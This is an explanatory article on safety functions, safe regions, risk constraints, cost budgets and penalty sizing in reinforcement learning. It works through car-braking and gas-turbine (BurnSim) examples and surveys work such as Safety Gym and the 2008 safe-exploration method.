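# Safety functions and safe regions in reinforcement learning

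## Safety scores, forbidden states and safe regions

In reinforcement learning, a safety function assigns a number to every state of an environment. A learning agent must avoid states with negative numbers. The term dates from 2008. Control engineers use much the same function under other names, such as "constraint function" and "margin function". Most examples come from robotics and involve cars, drones, humanoid robots or mechanical hands.

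A state can have a safety score well above zero even though failure is already unavoidable, because the agent is moving too fast or facing the wrong way. Methods that use safety functions therefore have to find the smaller set of states from which failure can still be avoided, which is harder than defining the score, and keep the agent in that set while it learns.

### Trial and error on real machines

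Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts on its *environment* in a series of steps. At each step it observes the *state*, the quantities that describe the situation (for a car, its position and speed), and picks an *action*, such as pressing the brake. The environment then moves to a new state (a *transition*), and the agent receives a *reward*, a number for how well the step served the task. The agent picks actions according to its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reinforcement learning for tasks with an obvious goal but no obvious way of reaching it, and give chess as the example.

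An agent usually starts without knowing what its actions do. It finds out by trying them, which is called *exploration*, and a common method is to act at random some of the time. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most exploration methods ignore how risky an action is, and that random exploration can damage or injure the agent, the learning system or something outside it. Their definition of safe reinforcement learning therefore covers learning as well as deployment. Under this definition, the agent should maximise its expected reward while performing reasonably, respecting safety constraints, or both. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) build on it.

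A crash in a simulator only requires a reset, but a crash on hardware can damage the robot. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot so that learning algorithms could try erratic movements on it in 80-minute runs. It learned to walk in about an hour. With one of the two algorithms, roughly one choice in four was random. A leg broke during a run and took ten minutes to repair, though a missing screw may have contributed, and the robot gradually wore holes in its feet. This happened even though the robot had oversized motors and joints that kept its limbs from hitting each other. For the other algorithm, the team cut the opening phase of purely random moves from 5,000 steps to 2,000, partly because those moves could damage the robot.

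Some robots can withstand random actions. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reports weeks of non-stop learning without a mechanical failure on a robot that works an Atari joystick. But the worst a random action can do there is lose the game, while in a car it could cause a crash.

### Turning a rule into a score

Each state s has a safety score l(s). In this report, states with l(s) ≥ 0 are *allowed* and states with l(s) < 0 are forbidden. The forbidden states make up the *failure set*. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same convention, but *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) counts a score of zero as failure. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the sign, so positive values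 mark forbidden states and its formulas need a minus sign in front to match this report's convention.

Many safety rules set a threshold, and subtraction turns it into a score. If some quantity g(s) must be at least h, the score is l(s) = g(s) − h. If it must be at most h, the score is l(s) = h − g(s). For example, the Open Ant's stronger motors cut out at 80 °C, so the score could be 80 minus the motor's temperature, and a motor at 65 °C would score 15.

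For obstacles, Derajić's score is the signed distance minus the clearance that the robot has to keep. The signed distance is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its surface and negative inside. If the robot is too big to treat as a point, the score is the lowest signed distance over all the points of its body. Rules can also be combined by taking the smallest of their scores, which is zero or above exactly when every rule holds.

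### A car that can no longer stop

A car is 10 m from a wall and driving towards it at 12 m/s, about 43 km/h. Its brakes can slow it by at most 6 m/s². The safety score is the distance to the wall, l(s) = d, so the car scores +10.

Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres, which here is 144/12 = 12, but the car has only 10. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car hits the wall 1.2 seconds later at 4.9 m/s. Gentler braking makes the impact worse. The score stays positive throughout those 1.2 seconds and reaches zero only at the wall, too late to help prevent the crash.

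What the driver needed was a second number, the *safety value function* V(s): the lowest score met from state s onward when the agent acts as safely as possible. In symbols, with the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on that follow under a policy π,

V(s) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(sₜ) ].

The inner part follows one policy and notes the worst score along the way. The outer part then picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. For the car that policy is full braking. The distance shrinks until the car stands still, so the worst moment is the stop itself, and

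V = d − v²/(2a) = 10 − 12 = −2.

The car's stopping distance is 2 m longer than its distance to the wall, so a collision is already unavoidable even though the current state is allowed.

V is the lowest score over a period that includes the present, so it can never be higher than l. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) defines the safety of a state recursively, as the lower of its current score and its future safety under the best control. For the car, the current score is +10 and the future safety is −2.

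The value of l depends only on the car's position, whereas V also depends on its speed and brakes. If the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s², the stopping distance drops to 9 m and V is +1, so the car is safe from the same position. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², V is −8. When the road conditions are uncertain, the cautious course is to compute V for the worst conditions that might occur. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) does this by treating the disturbance as an opponent.

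The agent must avoid both negative-score states and the states that lead to them unavoidably. If only negative-score states are banned, the agent can obey the ban at every step and still reach a state where every available action leads to a banned state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes this argument for any system with a set of states it should never visit.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate this in simulation with a car that can brake at 10 m/s² and chooses an action ten times a second. Braking reduces its reward, so it has no reason to brake unless a constraint requires it. The controller plans a few steps ahead and requires only that the car not hit the wall during those steps. With a short look-ahead, the car crashed from some starting points where braking earlier would have prevented the crash. In one run with a five-step look-ahead, the car was braking as hard as it could by the fourth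 step, but a collision was already inevitable. A look-ahead of ten steps, or one second, almost eliminated these crashes. The look-ahead needed depends on how long the machine takes to stop, which a constraint that only forbids collisions does not specify.

### Allowed, safe and certified

The *safe region* consists of the allowed states from which some policy can avoid the failure set forever. These are exactly the states with V(s) ≥ 0. For the car, the safe region is every state with d ≥ v²/(2a), and its boundary is a parabola. Derajić derives the same parabola for a robot and a wall, and calls the states between the parabola and the wall "inevitable collision states".

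The safe region requires only that some policy can keep the agent safe, and the agent's own policy may be much worse. Yang and colleagues also trained their car by reinforcement learning and mapped the states from which its current policy avoided the wall. After 10 rounds of training, this area was small, and fast cars crashed from states where braking could easily have prevented it. After 10,000 rounds, it nearly filled the safe region. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) computes this narrower kind of region for robots that follow a preset motion rule, which does not necessarily make them brake when braking would keep them safe.

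In practice, the agent is not given the whole safe region. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on keeping a rotating body's orientation within limits, notes that the exact region is often hard to compute for complex systems. It instead uses smaller sets with a known control law that keeps the system inside them. The *certified region* is the part of the safe region that an algorithm has so far shown to be safe.

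Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s², but tests so far have shown only that it can brake at 4 m/s² or more. At 12 m/s, the certified region then includes only states at least 18 m from the wall, although states between 12 m and 18 m are also safe. Better brake tests would enlarge the certified region. Overestimating the brakes would also enlarge it, but it would then include states from which the car cannot stop in time, and the mistake might not be discovered until the car crashed.

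| Distance to wall | Speed | Score l | Value V | Where the state lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12 m/s | +20 | +8 | certified |
| 15 m | 12 m/s | +15 | +3 | safe, not yet certified |
| 10 m | 12 m/s | +10 | −2 | allowed, but lost |
| 2 m | 0 m/s | +2 | +2 | certified |
| 1 m inside the wall | 0 m/s | −1 | −1 | failure set |

The certified region lies inside the safe region, which lies inside the allowed region. The table also shows that l does not measure danger. The car parked 2 m from the wall has a far lower score than the car moving at 12 m/s 10 m from the wall, but only the parked car will avoid a crash.

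For a car, one could skip the second function by choosing d − v²/(2a) as the score, which would make every allowed state safe. This works because the formula is known. Derajić notes that for realistic robots, with more state variables and irregular obstacles, the boundary has to be computed. It is usually more practical to write a simple score that people can check and use the second function to account for braking distances.

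Inconsistent vocabulary hides this distinction. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses "constraint set" for the allowed states and "safe set" for a set that the system can stay inside, given the limits of its controls. It calls the largest such set the "viability kernel". Yang and colleagues use the term "feasible regions". *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that failure states are often defined to include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable. That definition would put the car in the failure set at 10 m, before it hits the wall.

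### What a number adds to a label

The definitions alone do not require a graded score. A label of +1 for allowed states and −1 for forbidden ones would give the same failure set. It would also give the same safe region, because V would be +1 wherever the agent can avoid the forbidden states and −1 everywhere else.

Graded scores matter when a program has to find the safe region or steer by it. A car with V = −0.1 needed to brake slightly earlier, and one with V = −8 was never close to safe, but both get the label −1. A graded score also has a slope. Signed distance changes by one metre for every metre moved straight towards or away from an obstacle, and Derajić uses such gradients for planning and control. A label stays the same up to the edge, so an agent that learns from labels alone can reach the wall before the label changes. If the distance sensor can be off by half a metre, the designer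 can also allow for that error by requiring a score of 0.5 instead of 0.

The size of a safety score is meaningful only in its own units, however. Two metres of clearance and two degrees below a temperature limit both score +2, but this doesn't mean they are equally safe.

### Supplying the score, finding the region, staying inside

Everything in the car example can be calculated by hand. Most later work on safety functions deals with cases where this is not possible, and three questions recur in it.

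The first question is who supplies the score. A range sensor can measure the distance to a wall, but many harms can't be measured by a sensor. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that in practice the constraints may be only partly known, or unknown. Someone then has to write the score by hand or train a program to estimate it. Mistakes in the score affect every later step, so if l is wrong about which states are failures, even a perfect calculation of V will give the wrong safe region.

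The safe region must still be derived from the score. For the car, this took one formula and two state variables. A general method needs a model of the transitions, which a learning agent typically lacks at the start, and the computation required by the standard exact method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The braking problem is still used as a test case partly because the correct safe region is available for comparison. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) finds it by simulating full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds.

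The agent must also stay inside the safe region while it is still learning. Reward penalties and limits on the expected number of unsafe events discourage unsafe states but don't rule out each one. A *safety filter* is stricter, checking every action the agent proposes and replacing or adjusting any that would take the agent outside the region. *Barrier functions* limit how fast the agent may approach the region's edge.

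A filter needs to check only one step ahead if it uses V, because every state in the safe region has at least one action that leads to another state in the region, which is not true of the allowed states. Suppose the car is 13 m from the wall at 12 m/s, so that V is +1, and the filter checks its action ten times a second. Coasting for one step would bring the car to 11.8 m, where V is −0.2, so the filter must reject coasting and brake immediately. Full braking keeps V at +1. At 14 m, coasting for one step would leave V at +0.8, so the filter could allow it.

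That calculation uses the true strength of the brakes. An agent that doesn't know how its brakes behave can learn only by using them, but it can't tell where braking is safe until it has learned this. It can get around this problem if it can start in a small certified region far from the wall and use what it learns there to extend the region.

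## Earlier approaches: penalties, risk limits and cost budgets

Before 2008, most researchers who wanted to keep a learning agent safe changed its objective. They made it plan for unlucky outcomes, capped its probability of failure or its expected number of unsafe events, or subtracted a large penalty from its reward whenever it failed. None of these methods needs a graded safety score, and all of them are still in use.

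They all start from the ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, the expected *return*

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its face value. The trouble with an expected value is that a high average can hide a rare disaster.

### Planning for the worst luck

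Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the average with the worst case. Written in terms of rewards, the agent should find

max over π of [ min over w of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) ],

where w ranges over every course of events that can occur under policy π. García and Fernández reproduce an example of Heger's in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. The ordinary objective picks the first. But on a bad day the first policy returns only 44 + 2γ, whereas the second always returns 310 + 2γ, so Heger's criterion picks the second.

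Heger also adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, Heger's version sets

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ).

The estimate can only go down, so one bad outcome counts against an action permanently, even if the chance of a repeat is one in a million. García and Fernández report that when Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff with random movements, it was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett's compromise, which gave the best and worst next actions equal weight, was about as pessimistic, but its agent did sometimes reach the goal.

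Mihatsch and Neuneier, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), called the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Heger had already proposed a softer version that ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen probability. More recently, *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies risk-averse objectives for tasks without discounting, where the usual argument that the calculation converges can fail.

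Heger's criterion uses the lowest total reward that chance could produce, whereas the safety value function V uses the lowest safety score reached over time. Heger's criterion counts a crash only as a low reward, so a trip that collects high rewards before crashing can still score better than a low-reward trip without a crash.

### A limit on the probability of failure

A chemical plant may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) use this example to argue for keeping safety out of the reward. The return is the plant's yield, and they find it inappropriate for the same number to also account for an explosion that could kill people.

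They use a definition of risk that Geibel had published in 2001. Some states are *error states*, which correspond to the failure set, and a run ends when the agent enters one. The risk of a state s under a policy π is the probability of ever getting there:

ρ(s) = P( some later state is an error state | the agent starts in s and follows π ).

The agent maximises its return subject to ρ(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s of interest, where ρ(s) is the probability of reaching an error state from s and ω is a limit chosen by the designer. If the agent receives a cost of 1 on reaching an error state and 0 otherwise, the total cost of a run is 1 or 0, and its expected value is the probability of failure. The agent can therefore estimate risk with the same methods it uses for return.

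To satisfy the limit, Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected return and ξ is a weight. It starts with ξ = 0, which gives the policy with the least risk and shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then raises ξ in small steps until the risk of some state exceeds ω.

They tried this on a grid of 36 squares with error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and the other was in the far corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. With ω = 0.13, the least risky policy kept all 25 other squares within the limit, at an average return of 0.442. Ignoring risk raised the return to 0.46 because the policy headed for the nearer goal more often, but two squares exceeded the limit. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two that stayed within the limit. Heger's criterion can't rank policies on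 this grid because they all have the same worst case.

If risk and return use the same discount factor, weighting them in this way is equivalent to subtracting 1/ξ from the reward whenever the agent enters an error state. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The method is then a penalty, but the algorithm searches for the right size so that the designer doesn't have to guess it.

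Geibel and Wysotzki also controlled a simulated tank feeding a distillation column. The outflow had to stay close to a target, while the tank's level and the concentrations of two substances had to stay within set ranges. The learning algorithm's only safety signal was a 1 when a run broke a limit, although subtracting the current values from the limits could have given a graded safety score. García and Fernández point out that an agent learning from such a signal has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate the risk of reaching them, and for a helicopter that means repeated crashes.

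### Cost budgets

An unsafe event doesn't have to end the run. A *constrained Markov decision process*, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, gives every step a cost cₜ alongside its reward. The agent solves

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget, and either sum can be discounted. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit is the special case in which the only cost is a single 1 at failure, so their ω of 0.13 is a budget of 0.13.

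OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) turned this framework into a widely used test. A simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while staying out of marked hazard areas and not hitting fragile vases or moving objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the benchmark and its first results. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on all others. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set d = 25.

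An agent that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard area therefore meets the requirement exactly. So does an agent that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth in a hazard area, because the budget applies to the average. The benchmark lets users set the limit, and these experiments used 25. That may be reasonable for brushing against a vase, but it would be far too high for hitting pedestrians. If the unsafe event ends the episode, as a serious crash would, the total can never exceed 1, so every agent meets a budget of 25. A budget of 0.025 would then allow one crash in 40 episodes.

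Even this tolerant budget was hard to meet. Ray and colleagues compared ordinary algorithms with *Lagrangian* versions, which subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under. Across 18 environments, the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, almost eliminated cost above the budget but earned only 24% of ordinary PPO's return. On the four-legged robot, its return was close to zero. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty at each update, kept 78% of ordinary PPO's return but still had 59% of its excess cost.

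Safety Gym is now mainly of historical interest. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, partly because Safety Gym depended on simulation software that lost support after 2021. They added more robots, tasks with several agents and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. They compared algorithms using the same cost limit of 25, which PPO's Lagrangian version exceeded on 6 of 20 navigation tasks and Constrained Policy Optimization on 12. Tasks with a speed limit were easier, and on these the Lagrangian version's cost was 98% lower than PPO's and its reward 45% lower.

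### Constraints on every state

A ban requires l(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t. It can also be written as a budget of zero, with a cost of 1 for each visit to a forbidden state. Because costs are never negative, the expected total can be zero only if the agent has no chance of entering a forbidden state. If the budget d is above zero, the agent may accept some chance of entering one in exchange for more reward.

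Ray and colleagues mention one intermediate formulation, by Dalal and colleagues (2018), that limits the expected cost of the next action separately in each state. The agent cannot offset reckless behavior in one state with careful behavior in others, but the limit still averages over the actions that a randomized policy might take.

Another option is to limit the largest cost instead of the total. If the cost of a state is the negative of its safety score, c(s) = −l(s), this *maximum-cost* constraint is

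max over t of c(sₜ) ≤ 0.

The maximum cost is zero or less exactly when the lowest safety score is zero or more. The smallest maximum cost that any policy can achieve from s is therefore −V(s), where V is the safety value function. Suppose one robot goes 10 cm into a forbidden strip for 20 steps and another goes 2 m in for a single step. The first takes 20 unsafe steps and the second takes 1, so both stay within a budget of 25 unsafe steps. Their maximum costs are 0.1 and 2, so both break the ban, the second far more seriously.

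One advantage of budgets is that they remain achievable when the environment is random. If a gust of wind can crash a drone from any position, even with a tiny probability, no policy can satisfy a ban on crashes, and no region is safe against every gust. A limit on the probability of a crash still separates policies that crash rarely from those that crash often. *Safe Value Functions*, which otherwise argues for strict bans, recommends considering such a limit when no set of states is safe against every disturbance.

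Budgets are also easier to optimise than a maximum. A total cost has the same form as a total reward, so existing algorithms can estimate it and adjust a multiplier to control it. A maximum over time isn't a sum, so it needs a different recursion. *Safe Value Functions* describes compatibility with standard reinforcement learning as a key advantage of sums.

Ray and colleagues add that a designer who puts safety into the reward can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired behaviour, whereas a separate constraint lets the designer state the requirement directly. The constraint should also carry over from one task to another, since a rule against hitting people is relevant whatever a robot is building. Both points apply to bans as well.

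The objection to budgets is that they control the wrong quantity when a single event is catastrophic. García and Fernández argue that constraints on expected values don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and that the threshold is hard to choose. A budget seems the natural choice for harms that add up, such as wear, discomfort or minor scrapes. Where even one failure is unacceptable, a budget makes sense only if failure can't be ruled out entirely, and the budget d should then be a very small probability.

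### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest method is to replace the constraint with a large penalty for failure. Ray and colleagues warn that if the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Two theoretical results show how large a penalty is sufficient.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) considers an agent that collects rewards between r_min and r_max until it enters the failure set, where it stays forever and receives a penalty of C at every step. In some states outside the failure set, such as that of the car 10 m from the wall, the agent can no longer avoid failure. Thomas and colleagues assume that from any such state, failure follows within H steps whatever the agent does.

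Consider an action that leads to a lost or forbidden state. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and pays C from then on, so its return is at most

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ).

An action that keeps the agent in the safe region leaves it able to avoid failure for ever. Even if it earns only the minimum from then on, its return is at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first expression is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

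r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C has to exceed about 1.7 for H = 100 and about 151 for H = 500. A longer delay gives an agent that can no longer avoid failure more time to collect rewards, and discounting shrinks the penalty more.

A car travelling at 12 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 6 m/s² will hit the wall within 2 seconds once it can no longer stop in time, even under full braking. At ten decisions a second, H is 20, and a penalty of about 0.22 per step is enough. Slower failures need much larger penalties. A slow leak in a tank, or a battery running down far from a charger, could take thousands of steps to end in failure, and even at H = 1,000 the penalty has to exceed 23,000 per step.

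### When a penalty keeps the agent both safe and optimal

*Safe Value Functions* proves that a large enough penalty can keep an agent safe without making it overcautious. The agent incurs a penalty p once, on entering the failure set, and the proof assumes that an agent in a lost state fails within T steps. For every p above some finite threshold p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from the whole safe region and achieves the highest return that any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further changes nothing inside the safe region, because an optimal agent that starts there never incurs it.

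When the rewards run from 0 to 1 and the safe region might earn nothing at all, the paper's formula for discrete time steps becomes

p* = [ (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + 1/γ ] / γ^T.

A one-off penalty and a penalty at every step look very different, but paying C for ever is worth C/(1 − γ) at the moment of failure, or 100C when γ = 0.99. On that basis the two results nearly agree:

| Steps until failure | Penalty per step, Thomas and colleagues | Its value at failure | One-off penalty, *Safe Value Functions* |
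|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 13 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 177 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 15,300 |

Both formulas give sufficient penalties, but a smaller penalty may also be enough, depending on the reward. *Safe Value Functions* simulates a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the satellite receives a reward only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives the reward for being near the target at any speed, the penalty has to be 111 times the reward, even though the task is nearly the same. This is because the satellite also receives the second reward when it is passing the target too fast to avoid failure, and the penalty has to outweigh that reward.

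This suggests rewarding only behaviour that the agent can safely sustain, and applying the penalty as early as possible. If one lost state always leads to another, penalising the first shortens the delay before the penalty and so reduces the penalty required. If the task reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty works. The value function is then negative exactly on the states from which failure is unavoidable, so labelling the failure set is enough for the agent to recover the safe region.

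A fixed penalty can replace a ban in this way, but it can't reliably replace a budget. *Safe Value Functions* gives an example with a safe action that earns nothing and a fatal action that earns 1. The limit on discounted risk is set so that the best policy takes the fatal action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the fatal action, and above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the two actions are equally good, so a policy that always takes the fatal action scores as well as one that takes it 10% of the time.

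### What the two results assume

Both proofs require deterministic transitions, meaning that an action always has the same effect in a given state. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random transitions in an appendix, but it doesn't yield a usable penalty. They call an action unsafe if the probability of eventual failure is at least p (here a probability, not a penalty), and q is a lower bound on the probability that failure then comes within H steps. Their formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p, but the appendix also notes that q can't exceed p, so this condition can't be met. A larger penalty also does little to separate a "safe" action that fails with a probability just below p from an "unsafe" one that fails with probability p, because it lowers the value of both almost equally.

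The time to failure must also have an upper limit, and an engineer must know that limit to calculate the penalty. The satellite's continuous-time equations of motion don't provide one, so the simulation obtains it by dividing positions, speeds and time into a finite grid.

Finally, the guarantees apply to an exactly optimal policy. A neural network only approximates the values of states, and an error on one side of the boundary can affect the values on the other. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty is enough with such approximations. Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty with neural networks on four simulated walking and running robots. Their algorithm learned a model of the robot's movements and used it to predict ten steps ahead, so that many failures could occur in the model's predictions instead of in the environment. It matched or beat the returns of several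 safe-learning algorithms with a fraction of their violations, but did not eliminate them. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. In theory, the algorithm should have assumed the worst prediction among several models, but the team used the average because the worst case seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore, as Heger's criterion had.

Neither theorem guarantees safety during training. An agent that has no model and learns about danger only through a penalty has to fail before it discovers the penalty.

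## The safety function and backup policy of 2008

Researchers at Siemens wanted agents to learn on gas turbines in commercial service, so they could not accept failures during training. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, describes a way to explore such a plant without damaging it. The agent has a *safety function*, which estimates how badly an action could turn out, and a *backup policy*, which returns the plant to familiar conditions.

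Hans (2014) explains in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* that the controller has to adjust the split of the fuel flow at each burner so that the turbine delivers the required power with low emissions and little vibration. Operators traditionally choose these settings from tables and experience. A learning controller can account for more conditions than the tables cover and adapt as the turbine wears.

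Simulations had already shown that reinforcement learning could optimise complex plants from a practical amount of data, but the usual exploration methods for collecting that data include random actions. Hans and colleagues objected that earlier work on risk either assumed known dynamics or tolerated undesirable states during exploration. The only exception they knew of was apprenticeship learning, which relies on a teacher who acts safely and preferably near-optimally.

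### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

The definitions start from the ordinary reward and a threshold τ:

- A transition is *fatal* if its reward is below τ.
- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical, but at least one action there could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
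- A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

Actions get matching labels according to where they can lead with any positive probability, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal transition is fatal. A safe policy uses only safe actions in safe states, and from every critical state it returns to a safe state after finitely many non-fatal transitions.

If the reward depends only on the state reached, r − τ is that state's safety score l(s). The safe region then contains both the safe and the critical states. A single wrong action can make failure unavoidable in a critical state but not in a safe one.

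In the 2008 paper, the designer supplies a reward and a threshold, and the plant's behaviour then determines which states are labelled safe or unsafe. These labels are hard to obtain because the agent doesn't know the plant's behaviour when it starts. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) wrongly attributes to the paper a definition in which humans label the states.

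The method also has two preconditions. Safe policies must exist, and exploration must start in a safe state.

### A turbine that hums

Hans and colleagues tested their method on *BurnSim*, a simplified simulation of a real problem in turbine control. At high power, the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The state consists of the fuel setting f and the humming h. At each step the agent can lower the fuel by 0.05, keep it or raise it by 0.05, within a range from 0 to 0.95. The humming and reward are then

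hₜ₊₁ = max( 2fₜ₊₁hₜ, fₜ₊₁/5 )

rₜ = 4fₜ₊₁² − ( (hₜ₊₁ − fₜ₊₁/5)/5 )².

The humming grows at every step when the fuel setting is above 0.5, stays the same at exactly 0.5, and shrinks below 0.5 until it reaches a floor of f/5. The first term of the reward function rewards power, and the second subtracts a penalty for humming above the floor. The threshold is τ = −1, so the safety score is r + 1.

Suppose the agent starts with the fuel at zero and raises it at every step. At a setting of 0.80, the humming is 0.58 and the reward is 2.55. This state is safe, because the agent can still recover after any of the three actions. At 0.85, the humming is 0.98 and the reward has risen to 2.86, but the state is critical. The agent has to cut the fuel immediately, because keeping it constant for even one step would make a fatal transition unavoidable. At 0.90, the humming is 1.76 and the reward has risen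 again, to 3.14, but the state is supercritical and the turbine can no longer be saved. Even if the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the fourth step brings a reward of −1.99.

The gap between the current reward and the outcome is wider at a fuel setting of 0.95. With humming at 3, the state's own reward is

4 × 0.95² − ((3 − 0.19)/5)² = 3.61 − 0.32 = 3.29.

Cutting the fuel at every step then gives:

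| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 5.40 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 9.18 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 14.69 | −5.88 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 52.93 | −110.6 |

No other sequence of actions avoids a fatal transition by the third step. Cutting the fuel every time gives the lowest possible humming at that step, 14.69, and the reward is then at most −4.8, even with the power earned at a fuel setting of 0.95. If the agent keeps the fuel at 0.95, the rewards are 2.40, −0.92 and −13.0.

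A turbine that reaches 0.95 from a lower setting has humming of at least 3.35, so a value of 3 is slightly too low. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2013) calculate in their patent on the method, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, that humming then rises to 59.14 even if the fuel is reduced at once, and that the reward falls to −138.45.

### How much humming is too much

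At a fuel setting of 0.95, the reward stays at or above −1 as long as

((h − 0.19)/5)² ≤ 4.61,

which allows humming up to 10.9. To find out how much humming the agent can still recover from, one has to follow it down. The humming stops growing only once the fuel reaches 0.5, and on the way there it grows by a factor of

1.8 × 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0 = 17.64.

At 0.5 the power term is 1, so the reward stays at or above −1 only if ((h − 0.1)/5)² ≤ 2, which means humming of at most 7.17. The humming at 0.95 must therefore have been at most 7.17/17.64 = 0.41, about a twenty-seventh of what the reward alone would allow at 0.95.

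The same calculation for other fuel settings gives the boundary of the safe region:

| Fuel | Lowest humming on the way up | Highest humming with recovery possible | Highest humming with reward at least −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 6.52 | 7.93 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.18 | 8.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 9.59 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 10.03 |
| 0.90 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 10.48 |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.41 | 10.93 |

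As fuel rises, the reward function permits more humming, but the safe region permits less. An agent that starts at low fuel can briefly visit a fuel level of 0.85 but should never go to 0.90 or 0.95, even though the immediate reward at those levels doesn't indicate a problem.

### Estimating the lowest reward to come

These limits come from known equations. An exploring agent has only its own observations, so Hans and colleagues have it estimate

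R(s, a) = min( r₀, r₁, r₂, … ),

where r₀ is the reward for taking action a in state s and the later rewards are those received while the backup policy is in control. They call this the *min-reward function*, and it serves as their safety function. The agent may try an action if the estimate is at least τ. Despite the shared name, it is closer to the safety value function V than to the score l, because it looks ahead.

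The min-reward function assumes that the backup policy takes over after the action, whereas V assumes that the best possible policy does. An exact min-reward function may therefore reject an action that another policy could recover from, but it never accepts one that no policy could recover from. For example, when the turbine is at a fuel setting of 0.85 with humming at 0.98, a backup policy that cuts the fuel at once brings the setting to 0.5 with humming at 5.7, below the limit of 7.17. If the backup policy waits one step before cutting the fuel, humming reaches 9.6. With this slower policy, the agent should refuse to enter the state at 0.85, even though a faster policy could recover from it.

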